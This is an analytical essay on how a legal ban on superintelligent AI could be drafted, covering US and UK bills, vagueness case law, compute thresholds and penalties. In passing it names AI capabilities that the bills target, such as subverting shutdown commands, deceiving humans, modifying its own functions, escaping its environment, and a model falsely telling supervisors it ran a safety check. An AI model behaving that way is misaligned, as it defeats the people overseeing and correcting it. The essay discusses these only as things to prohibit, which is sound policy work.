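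An AI statute that borrowed the good-faith defence from fraud law would need to distinguish between two sincere beliefs. A developer's belief that its superintelligence would be safe should be no defence if the offence is building the system, because the developer still intended to build it. A belief that the model would fall short of superintelligence is different, because the developer did not intend the forbidden result. Without this distinction, courts might acquit the developers most confident that their systems are safe, whom the sponsors most want to restrain.

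Courts have also had a lot of practice applying fraud law. According to OpenJurist, 1,272 later decisions cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Durland*, 53 of them by the Supreme Court itself. Each new case helped lawyers predict the next. A superintelligence ban would start with no decisions, and if the ban worked, courts might never issue many, because few companies would risk a test case.

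Courts made many mistakes in those fraud cases. Judges let prosecutors use theories that the Supreme Court later rejected, and Congress in turn corrected the Court. Society could tolerate these mistakes because even an enormous fraud leaves courts able to correct them. Hernandez's point about errors that nobody survives to correct is therefore a good objection to relying on case law alone, but a weaker one to open wording, since exact thresholds produce errors too.

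### A list with "anything equivalent" at the end

A middle course is to list the known methods and add a clause for unknown ones. In the discussion of *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, one commenter wanted American and Chinese leaders to forbid a long list of activities, along with any new route to superintelligence. The commenter argued that both parts are needed because nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence, so nobody can write a complete list. The commenter noted that the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein could see that nuclear fission was dangerous but could not have drafted rules for centrifuges.

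The commenter gave reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as an example of a surprise. The commenter says university researchers could add this ability to an existing model for less than $5,000 about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. A list drawn up the previous summer would probably have omitted the technique, and a limit on large training runs would not have covered it because it was so cheap.

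American drug law already bans some substances without listing them. Chemists used to alter a banned drug by a few atoms and sell the result legally. Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Act of 1986, a substance intended for human consumption counts as a banned drug if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a listed one and it has, or the seller claims it has, a substantially similar effect. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or that it had those features.

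An AI version of the drug analogue law would be harder to write. The drug law tests for similar structure as well as similar effect, and the structure test keeps strong coffee from counting as an analogue of an illegal stimulant. Two AI systems can have similar abilities and very different designs, so a clause covering new methods would have to rely on effect alone. That would make it an outcome-defined ban, and its drafters would still have to define the outcome.

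Courts may also read a general phrase narrowly when it follows a list. John Yates, a fishing captain, had undersized grouper thrown overboard to hide them from inspectors, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object". Although a fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense, the Supreme Court threw out that conviction in *Yates v. United States* (2015). Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the phrase covered only objects used to store information. A legislature that wanted its final clause to cover unfamiliar designs would need to say so plainly.

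Even so, the list would settle most ordinary cases. Companies would know that the named methods were forbidden, and courts would need the broader clause only when someone tried a new method. That is an advantage over a ban on superintelligence with no list, though it helps least with the surprises that worried the commenter.

### Proving intent from a company's own documents

If a ban depends on purpose, prosecutors need evidence of purpose, and AI companies have published a good deal of it. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that most of the leading companies have publicly said they are trying to build superintelligence, though some avoid the word. Meta has named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

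Internal records could be more revealing. A research plan might list superintelligence as a milestone, a budget might include the chips needed to reach it, and a bonus scheme might reward staff for achieving it. Prosecutors in fraud cases routinely infer intent from such records, because few fraudsters admit it in writing. Investigators would still have to find out that the records existed, as they do in fraud cases.

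Evidence of purpose would also spare prosecutors a difficult scientific argument, because the court would examine a company's plans instead of predicting what an unfinished model might become. *Durland* did not require the letters to be capable of deceiving anyone, and English law allows a conviction for attempting a crime that was impossible on the facts. A ban on attempts could likewise apply to a company that was seriously trying to build superintelligence, even if its approach would not have worked.

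The obvious defence is that the talk of superintelligence was only marketing, and a jury might accept that an executive was exaggerating to attract customers. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* describes "superintelligence" as both a technical goal and a buzzword that technology companies have adopted. Bourgon finds the marketing explanation unconvincing because several of the executives wrote about superintelligence and its dangers before they ran these companies, and because warning people of extinction is an odd way to avoid regulation.

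The defence could also be expensive, because a company that had raised billions to build superintelligence and then swore in court that it never meant to would risk being sued by its investors. If it had lied to them about its plans, prosecutors might even have a fraud case like *Durland*. Its lawyers would argue that vague optimism is not a promise, which American courts often accept in securities cases. That argument would be weaker if the company had made specific claims to investors.

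Public statements would become less useful as evidence once a ban took effect, because companies would stop announcing that they intended to break it. Old statements could still help to show what a continuing project was for, but a defendant would say that its plans had changed when the law did. In new documents, companies would write about research assistants and productivity. TsviBT anticipated this, worrying that developers would claim to be making a "generalist scientist tool-AI", good at thinking but bad at acting on its own.

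Renaming a product may not be enough to escape a ban. Under English law, a jury may find that someone intended a result they did not want if they knew it was virtually certain to follow. A developer that knew its "research assistant" would outperform people at every intellectual task could hardly claim to have intended something else. Prosecutors would still need to show that the developer knew this, and would need a definition of superintelligence to compare the product with. Bourgon himself says that there is no single standard definition. His own, a system better than any human at every cognitive task, is more demanding than the one in the American bill, so a company could honestly deny pursuing superintelligence as he defines it while working towards a system that meets the bill's definition.

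### Accidental and reckless development

A company may also build a forbidden system without meaning to. Suppose it makes a larger model to get a better programming assistant, and the model turns out to be far more capable than anyone on the project expected. A prosecutor who read all of the company's plans, budgets and emails would find no intent to build superintelligence, because the company had none.

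An offence of recklessness would reach some of these cases. In English criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they know of a risk and take it unreasonably. The company's documents could again be important, since a safety team might have warned that the next model could breach the ban. The "reckless disregard" test in ControlAI's draft would let prosecutors use such a warning. But a recklessness offence is less like fraud, which requires intent under the American statutes, and the result of a case would depend more on how well the company understood its own model.

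General statements about danger would be weaker evidence. Bourgon recalls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI going really badly at 25%. That estimate would show that he took the danger seriously, but a jury would also need evidence that he knew a particular training run was likely to produce a banned system.

Some developers would have no warning that their model had a banned capability, or would have taken every reasonable precaution against it. A criminal law modelled on fraud would acquit them, and most people would probably think that fair. But the model would still exist and be just as dangerous. Dealing with it would require civil powers that need no proof of fault, such as confiscation, and officials could use those only if they could establish what the model could do.

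## The objection that such a ban is too vague and catches too much

Critics of the bills expect officials to use such powers, and the criminal penalties behind them, against systems that endanger nobody. Some say the wording is vague, meaning people cannot tell what it covers. Others say it is overbroad, meaning it clearly covers things that should be lawful. A by-law against "annoying" music in a park is vague because a busker cannot know what will annoy passers-by. A by-law against all music in the park is clear but overbroad, because a parent who hums to a baby would break it. Critics often treat the two complaints as one, but a clearer definition fixes only vagueness.

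### Dean Ball's argument

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In late 2025 he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is behind the Statement on Superintelligence. In the transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball calls the idea of a ban "quite nebulous". He argues that a ban needs a statutory definition, and that any definition legislators could agree on would also forbid things people want.

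Ball asked listeners to imagine a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences within a decade. It writes code and reasons about law better than anyone, and it speeds up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers that Tegmark feared. He saw no reason it wouldn't count as superintelligent.

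The American bill's sponsors had not yet published a definition when he said this, but the one they later chose has the problem he predicted. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as covering an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that is able to destroy or disempower humanity. This is narrower than their earlier summary, which included systems that matched people across a broad range of tasks. But it leaves open whether mathematics counts as one domain or many, and whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Because the definition joins its two criteria with "or", Ball's system would be illegal if it met the first, even if it were harmless.

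Ball expected officials to deal with the difficulty by drawing a line between two generations of models, for example by allowing GPT-6 but deciding that GPT-7 was too frightening. Somebody would still have to build large parts of GPT-7 to find out whether it was safe, and only a group with official permission could do that. He feared that this group would become a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel".

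Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could name outcomes that society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the US government or help for terrorists making biological weapons, and leave companies to show that their systems would not cause them. Ball expected legislators to extend the list, adding that a model must not cause job losses. He also expected businesses that feared competition to use the rules as a "cudgel" against useful technology.

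He illustrated this with two imaginary panels. In the first, the nine Supreme Court justices vote in public on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He would oppose such a law for other reasons, but the results would not worry him, and he expected a 9–0 vote that a useful GPT-7 was not likely to do so. In the second, union representatives and other interested parties vote on whether the same model might harm the economy, and he thought they could well block it. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with a single requirement about overthrowing the government.

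Ball's example of the justices weakens his complaint about definitions. "Likely to take over the world" is no more exact than "superintelligence", yet he trusted the justices to apply it sensibly. He was more worried about how many kinds of harm the law would cover and who would judge them.

The two men also disagreed about how much a mistaken ban would matter. Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without something like drug regulation for AI. Banning a dozen useful systems might be justified on Tegmark's estimate, but banning even one would be a serious loss on Ball's. Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, an introduction to the debate by the podcaster Nathan Labenz. Labenz had signed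 the Statement on Superintelligence, but he conceded that turning it into effective policy would not be easy.

### Whether the wording can wait

Tegmark said the Statement was vague on purpose, and compared it to early demands for a ban on child pornography. The public agreed that there should be a ban, and experts then settled the age cutoff for a child and what counts as pornography.

American law developed roughly in that way, but clear wording did not keep it from covering too much. Federal law defines a minor as anyone under 18 and lists the sexual acts it covers. In 1996 Congress extended the ban to images that only "appear to be" of minors. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), partly because it would have covered serious films in which adult actors play teenagers.

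Ball wanted the definition first because people use "superintelligence" to mean different things. He said the AI Action Plan avoided the word because its many authors could not be sure they all meant the same thing by it. The confusion has grown since then. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that President Trump had said government documents would from then on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". This would not change the meaning of a statute that defines its own terms, but it would make a short bill that used the word without defining it harder to interpret.

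An essay in the magazine Persuasion goes further than Ball and argues that one cannot ban what does not exist. That is wrong as a general claim about law, because Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person. But Parliament could describe the act precisely, as placing in a woman an embryo created by means other than fertilisation. Nobody can yet describe the making of superintelligence so precisely, so the essay's point is better taken as a warning about definitions.

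### *Reason*'s reading of the American bill

In the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026, Del Schlangen made the more specific charge that the American bill covers more than finished superintelligence. It also prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even for use inside their own company.

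The first item on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen compared this with the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. Schlangen concluded that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already make.

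Reason also cites an early November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen acknowledged that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but pointed out that no such adverb qualifies "automate".

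A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, and "automate" is less clear than Schlangen suggests. It could mean doing a researcher's whole job or only part of it. The bill's text is also broader than the explanation that Casar, its sponsor, gave reporters. He described recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input, which would allow a model that writes code for human researchers. But the bill never defines the term, and "greatly accelerate" covers a model that makes human researchers much faster.

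Casar may want the ban to cover some present systems. In the press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to replace humans in developing new AI. If he does want that, the breadth *Reason* objects to is a policy choice rather than a drafting mistake. *Reason*'s complaint that the bill would punish current AI for what future AI might do applies to every ban on precursor capabilities, including the one Hernandez wants.

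A law that covers most leading models also lets officials choose whom to pursue. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but warns of political interference, because one cabinet-level department would write the safety rules, review models and order companies to remove abilities. Officials could interfere by being lenient. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", so his appointees might interpret the ban so narrowly that no company would break it. The next president's appointees could then prosecute companies over the same models.

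### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness under the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law fails if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it gives so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement by police, prosecutors and judges.

*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) shows why courts care about enforcement. California required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when an officer asked. Police stopped Edward Lawson, who liked to walk, about 15 times in two years. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it let each officer decide what identification was good enough.

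The most important recent case relevant to an AI ban is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson admitted possessing a gun illegally, which normally carried up to ten years in prison. A federal statute required at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a sawn-off shotgun, which prosecutors said fell into that last category.

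The Court held that the added clause was unconstitutionally vague because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate how dangerous that version was, and then decide how much danger was enough for the clause to apply. The Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases, and lower courts still disagreed. But the justices said they did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

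The words "could lead to" in the American bill raise a similar problem. To decide whether a new ability is a precursor, a judge would have to imagine a route from that ability to a superintelligence that nobody has built, estimate how plausible the route is, and decide how plausible it has to be. The six listed characteristics help only if a court treats them as the whole definition. If they are just examples, they may help no more than the four crimes in *Johnson*, which the Court found too different from one another to serve as a guide.

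### Open wording that the Supreme Court has tolerated

In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a trading company challenged the criminal part of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies. They argued that, because the Court had recently read the Act to cover only unreasonable restraints of trade, nobody could know in advance what a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Holmes replied that the law is "full of instances" in which someone's fate depends on judging a matter of degree correctly. For example, whether a killing is murder or a lesser crime can depend on how dangerous the act was. The Court upheld the statute but reversed the convictions because of errors at the trial.

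A year later Holmes wrote the opinion that struck down a Kentucky law in *International Harvester v. Kentucky*. Whether companies had broken the law depended on the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price the goods would have fetched under normal market conditions. Holmes thought it unfair to make businesses guess, under threat of prosecution, what would have happened in an imaginary market. *Nash* and *International Harvester* fit well with *Johnson*, decided a century later. A court can ask how dangerous a particular model is, even if the answer is a matter of degree, but its inquiry is much harder to justify if it has to ask what the model might have led to in a hypothetical future.

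*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) helps the bills' supporters more. An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop that sold records and smoking accessories objected that it could not tell which items those were. The Court upheld the ordinance. It said that courts should tolerate more vagueness when penalties are civil, and also in business regulation, because companies can read the law before they act and ask officials what it means. A requirement of knowledge or intent can also make up for some vagueness, since a shopkeeper who markets a pipe for smoking cannabis knows that he is marketing it for that use.

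The point about business regulation applies strongly to frontier developers because they have more legal resources than a record shop. But the point about penalties counts against the American bill, because Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison, whereas the village imposed fines of up to $500.

Drug law is a closer match for the penalties. Violating the Controlled Substance Analogue Act, which covers drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones, can also lead to long prison terms. Stephen McFadden, who sold synthetic stimulants as "bath salts", argued that this wording would be too vague unless prosecutors had to prove what he knew. The Supreme Court said in *McFadden* that the Act's knowledge requirement reduced any vagueness.

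The knowledge requirement does not settle every case. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a stimulant called AET because expert chemists disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a banned drug. The judge reasoned that if the experts could not agree, the defendants could hardly have known. Most other courts have upheld the Act. But an AI company could cite the Colorado decision, and it could easily find respected scientists to say that its model was nowhere near superintelligence.

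### Legal certainty in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test. It interprets Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law, to mean that people must be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what will make them criminally liable.

*Cantoni v. France* (1996) is especially relevant because it concerned a definition by effect. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicinal products, which it defined partly as products that people could take to restore, correct or modify the body's functions. A court convicted Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager, for selling products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. He complained that the definition was too uncertain, and French courts had disagreed about some of these products. The Strasbourg court ruled against him because general definitions always have doubtful cases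 at the edges, and a professional trader can be expected to take special care and get advice.

The British bill would probably benefit from this reasoning. As Mondaq quotes it, the definition covers a system that can seriously damage national security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities in their work. The damage must be serious and must result from the capability. This excludes most software, including a program that helps motorists avoid speed cameras, even though "circumvent" on its own could describe it. The doubtful cases would be systems that might defeat a police force or a ministry but probably could not.

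A British defendant who won this argument would also gain less than an American one, because UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can interpret it narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

### Two phrases under the tests

A ban could also cover any model that "can easily be modified to exhibit" a forbidden ability. Without this clause, a company could train a dangerous model, add refusals that are easy to remove and call the model safe. But the phrase doesn't specify who does the modifying, how long they have or how much they may spend.

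Officials and courts have applied similar wording in American gun law, which defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule listing what officials should consider, such as the time, skill, equipment and money the conversion takes. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), noting that a person who had never seen one gun kit before had turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The case concerned what the statute covered, not whether it was vague, but it shows how a court can decide such a question. An AI regulator could give three engineers a week and $10,000 and see whether they can bring out the banned ability. The result would be a fact about a real model, as *Johnson* requires.

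Two difficulties would remain. First, the phrase is only as clear as the ability it names, so "easily be modified to exhibit superintelligence" is as uncertain as "superintelligence". Second, a modification that is hard today may become easy. If researchers publish a cheap new method, as happened with reasoning models, a lawful model could become illegal within a month although its developer has done nothing. A developer that has let the public download the model cannot recall the copies, and everyone who keeps one would possess a banned system.

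A ban on systems able to "deceive humans" has a worse problem, because "deceive" has at least two meanings. If a system deceives people whenever it gives them a false belief, the ban covers a satnav with an old map, every chatbot that gets a date wrong, and programs that bluff at poker. If deception requires an intention to mislead, prosecutors would have to prove what a machine intended, and neither lawyers nor scientists have an agreed test for that. The words "able to" broaden the ban further, to any model that can write a convincing villain, since the same skill lets it write a convincing lie.

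The ban on deception is more vulnerable in court. Its broad meaning is clear but covers far too much, and nobody knows how to apply the narrow one. Officials could choose whichever meaning suited them, which is the problem the Supreme Court saw in *Kolender*. "Easily", by contrast, raises a question of degree, which judges decide all the time. A legislature that wanted to ban deception would do better to name the conduct, such as a model telling its supervisors it has run a safety check when it has not.

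### Whether other provisions would cure the problem

Requiring recklessness would protect a developer who had no idea that its model was dangerous. That helps with fair notice, though less than the knowledge requirement in *McFadden* did. But *Reason* lists the recklessness test among the bill's faults because people could go to prison without meaning to break the law. Whether the test makes the bill fairer depends on the alternative, since it is more lenient than strict liability but harsher than requiring intent.

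Requiring proof of a mental element, such as recklessness, does not make up for a missing definition. Nobody can say whether a poker program's developer was reckless about breaking the ban without first settling whether the program "deceives humans". Officials would also be as free as before to choose whom to accuse.

Guidance from the new department would help more, especially with a word like "easily". Courts consider an agency's interpretation when they decide whether a law is vague, and they are reluctant to convict someone who relied on official advice. However, since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and a new administration can withdraw guidance. Congress could reduce both risks by expressly telling the department to define the terms by regulation, because courts still respect such delegations and an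 agency has to follow a public procedure to change a regulation.

With advance rulings, a company could describe a project and learn whether it was allowed before spending money on it. In 1973, the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on the political activities of federal employees, partly because employees who were unsure of the rules could ask the Civil Service Commission. An AI developer would have a harder question to ask, because by the time it knows what a model can do, it may already possess something illegal. A useful ruling would have to cover the planned training run and protect a company that stopped and reported an unexpected result.

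None of this would do much about overbreadth. Outside areas such as free speech, American courts rarely strike down a law just because it forbids harmless things along with harmful ones. Developers might argue that code is speech, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But that protection is not absolute, and it is unclear how far it extends to the numbers inside a trained model. A constitutional ban could therefore still outlaw Ball's harmless mathematician.

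Congress would have to solve that problem in the definition. It could replace the "or" between the two halves with "and", so that the ban covered only systems that both exceed human performance in most domains and can destroy or disempower humanity. That would make Ball's system lawful, but it would also allow a system that could design a devastating virus and do little else, unless another clause covered it. Prosecutors would also have to prove the dangerous ability in every case.

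## Proposals that join an outcome ban to measurable triggers

English courts once had to decide whether a driver who had been drinking was unfit to drive. Doctors described how well the suspect had walked along a line, and juries often gave him the benefit of the doubt. In 1967 Parliament made it a separate offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. It kept the older offence of driving while unfit, which still covers drivers impaired by a smaller amount.

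Some AI proposals combine a ban on an outcome with controls on something officials can check sooner, such as the size of a training run. Supporters think each part makes up for a weakness in the other. A compute limit misses a dangerous model trained with less compute than the limit, and an outcome ban gives inspectors little to check until the model exists.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most elaborate of these proposals. Its sponsors say they are holding AI companies to their own promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Those promises depended on an outcome, and each company decided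 for itself whether it had occurred. The bill would give that decision to a government department. Supporters quoted by the Los Angeles Times include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### How the definition changed in September

The sponsors described the bill on 3 September 2026 and again when Sanders introduced it on 23 September. Both descriptions summarise the bill rather than quote its text, but they differ in ways that would matter in court. The first, from Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers only systems that exceed human performance across "most domains".

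Suppose officials divided intellectual work into 100 domains and compared three models with a competent professional in each.

| Model | Better than the professional | Equal | Worse | Description of 3 September | Description of 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 15 domains | 45 | 40 | Covered | Not covered |
| Scientific specialist | 30 | 0 | 70 | Probably covered | Not covered |
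| Near-universal expert | 70 | 20 | 10 | Covered | Covered |

The later wording would allow even a model that equalled the professional in all 100 domains, as long as it was better in no more than half of them. Many people would call that model AGI, so the wording went from nearly banning AGI to banning only something beyond it. The change partly addresses the complaint that the bill is too broad, but nobody has settled how to count the domains.

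The first description also covered a system that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The second does not mention modification, so it might allow a company to keep a model just below that level, although the department would supervise advanced models throughout their development.

The other half of the definition, about humanity losing control, changed less. The September 3 summary included "undermining" the US government, while the later one mentions only overthrowing it. A system that spread false stories about an election might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it, so the narrower wording removes a class of arguable cases.

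The later summary also refers simply to a system capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. The Los Angeles Times and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* both describe a system able to plan and execute this. The difference matters for a program that can design a lethal virus but do nothing else, because a person would have to make the virus and release it. If the law requires both planning and execution, the program falls outside the definition of superintelligence, and prosecutors would need another clause.

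### The precursor characteristics

The other clause bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These characteristics include the automation of AI research and hacking, which *Reason* discussed. Roll Call also lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The weapons item would cover the virus program even if it could do little else.

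The sponsors seem to have changed their minds about how to treat such abilities. On 3 September, Sanders's press release listed systems able to subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. In the summary issued with it, the future agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A ban makes it illegal to have the system at all, whereas under supervised removal a developer breaks the law only by refusing to remove the ability when told to. The bill as introduced bans precursors and also creates a department to supervise removals, so a company that discovered a forbidden ability would want to know whether reporting it promptly would protect it from prosecution.

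The bill calls all these abilities "precursors," which it defines as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Automated AI research fits that definition, but weapons design does not. A model that helps a chemist make nerve gas is already dangerous, but it does not bring superintelligence closer. A defendant would argue that such a model falls outside the definition, and prosecutors would answer that Congress put weapons on the list. Congress could easily avoid this dispute by calling the items "prohibited capabilities" and dropping the link to superintelligence.

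Officials could measure some of the banned capabilities. To test for uplift, they might ask 40 chemistry students to plan the steps of a harmless task that resembles weapons work, and give the model to only half of them. If 12 of the 20 students with the model succeed, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, the model has clearly helped. But a good textbook also helps, so the law or the department would have to decide how large the difference must be and what to compare the model with.

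For self-modification, officials would have to decide what "modify its own functions" covers. Some AI agents keep notes that they reread at the start of each task, and editing those notes changes how they behave. The phrase could describe that, or it could describe an agent retraining itself and altering the internal numbers that determine its abilities, which would be much more worrying. The precursor clause would let officials act earlier than the ban on superintelligence would, but they would still have to argue about definitions.

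### The pause at 10²⁵ operations

The compute threshold is much easier to apply. According to The Standard, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ "integer or floating-point operations", and the new department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. Developers mostly train models with floating-point arithmetic, which can handle fractional numbers such as 0.037, but a law that counted only those operations would give them a reason to switch to integer arithmetic.

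The European Union's AI Act applies a milder rule at the same figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A company may argue that its model is an exception. The American bill would stop work on every model above that figure, dangerous or not. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would immediately apply to a large part of the industry.

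During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. Fine-tuning is a short period of further training that developers use to correct faults as well as to add abilities. Suppose a user discovered that a public chatbot would explain how to poison a reservoir. As The Standard describes the pause, the developer could block the question with a separate filter or withdraw the chatbot, but it could not retrain the model to refuse. The sponsors should allow repairs that the government approves.

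The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Politicians who dislike a regulator can usually weaken it by leaving posts empty, but under this bill empty posts would prolong the pause. An administration that wanted AI development to resume would therefore have a reason to hire people, though it might hire them hastily and issue undemanding rules. Until the department was running, the Justice Department would most likely have to enforce the pause, and it may have few people able to read a training log.

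### Permission after the pause

Once the pause ended, the department would license advanced models. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also inspect them before release and order a company to modify a dangerous model, disable it or disconnect it from the internet.

A company that wanted to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations would submit its plans, wait for authorisation, train the model, and then wait again while the department examined the result. Skipping a step would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. Licensing laws commonly work this way. To convict someone of flying without a licence, a prosecutor doesn't have to show that they fly badly.

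An earlier Senate bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require testing without imposing a ban. Under S. 2938, developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying their systems, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control, according to congress.wiki, a site that publishes the text of bills. Officials would also prepare options for preventing these outcomes, including nationalisation, and send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days. Hawley and Blumenthal would gather evidence before any decision about prohibition, whereas Sanders and Casar would prohibit superintelligence at once and stop the largest projects while the department worked out the details.

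The 2025 bill also defined superintelligence more narrowly. A system had to have several features, including working on its own for long periods, matching or exceeding people in most domains, and potentially being able to change itself in ways that could defeat human control. Dean Ball's harmless mathematician would probably fall outside this definition because it would lack the last feature. In 2026, the American sponsors borrowed some of this language but made outperforming people enough by itself to qualify.

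### Who would be punished

Tom's Guide reports that the 20-year sentences for recklessness would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals who belong to no company. Those individuals would include a programmer working alone who downloaded a powerful model and deliberately removed its limits. The Standard adds that other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Together, the accounts suggest that the longest sentences are for those who give the orders, and that an engineer who carried them out would more likely be banned from the industry than imprisoned.

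A measurable trigger makes it easier to prove both that the act occurred and that it was reckless. An executive who reserves 10,000 chips for a month can hardly deny knowing that the project will pass 10²⁵ operations.

According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the "corporate death penalty" would revoke a company's charter and force it to dissolve. American companies get their charters from states, so a federal order revoking one would probably face a constitutional challenge.

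Dissolving an AI developer would also leave the danger in place, because its property would be sold to pay its creditors, and its most valuable property might be the illegal model. Two other powers deal with this. The government could take intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Prosecutors might also hesitate to use such a severe penalty. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded documents about Enron. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, collapsed. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had misdirected the jury, but by then little of the firm was left. Dissolving Google because of one model would affect far more people. Officials could more credibly threaten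 to withdraw a company's authorisation to develop AI, a penalty that Tom's Guide also lists.

### The British bill and Miotti's case for prohibition

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connected the American and British bills with a growing fear that powerful systems are escaping human control. The two bills are drafted very differently. The British one, ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, has no numerical threshold, and it covers a system only if the system meets its national security test, however far the system outperforms people. Ball's mathematician would therefore be lawful in Britain unless it could also damage national security, as would a system far better than any human at medicine or chess.

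The British test depends heavily on the government's cooperation. UK statutes do not define national security, and judges generally accept ministers' assessment of it. In September 2025, prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China. The Director of Public Prosecutions said the government had not supplied the evidence he needed to show that China was a threat to national security at the time. A case under ControlAI's bill could fail in the same way if ministers did not want to prosecute a leading AI company, whereas prosecutors would not need a minister's opinion to prove that a company had exceeded a compute threshold.

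Even with the bill's "reckless disregard" test, prosecutors would have to prove what the system could do, or was likely to be able to do, and would have no simpler offence to charge instead.

Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, wants measurable triggers as well as an outcome ban. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he published with three co-authors in 2024, argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that governments should prevent anyone from building one for 20 years while they develop the institutions and science to handle it. It would also ban AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed, and it proposes licences for large training runs and data centres.

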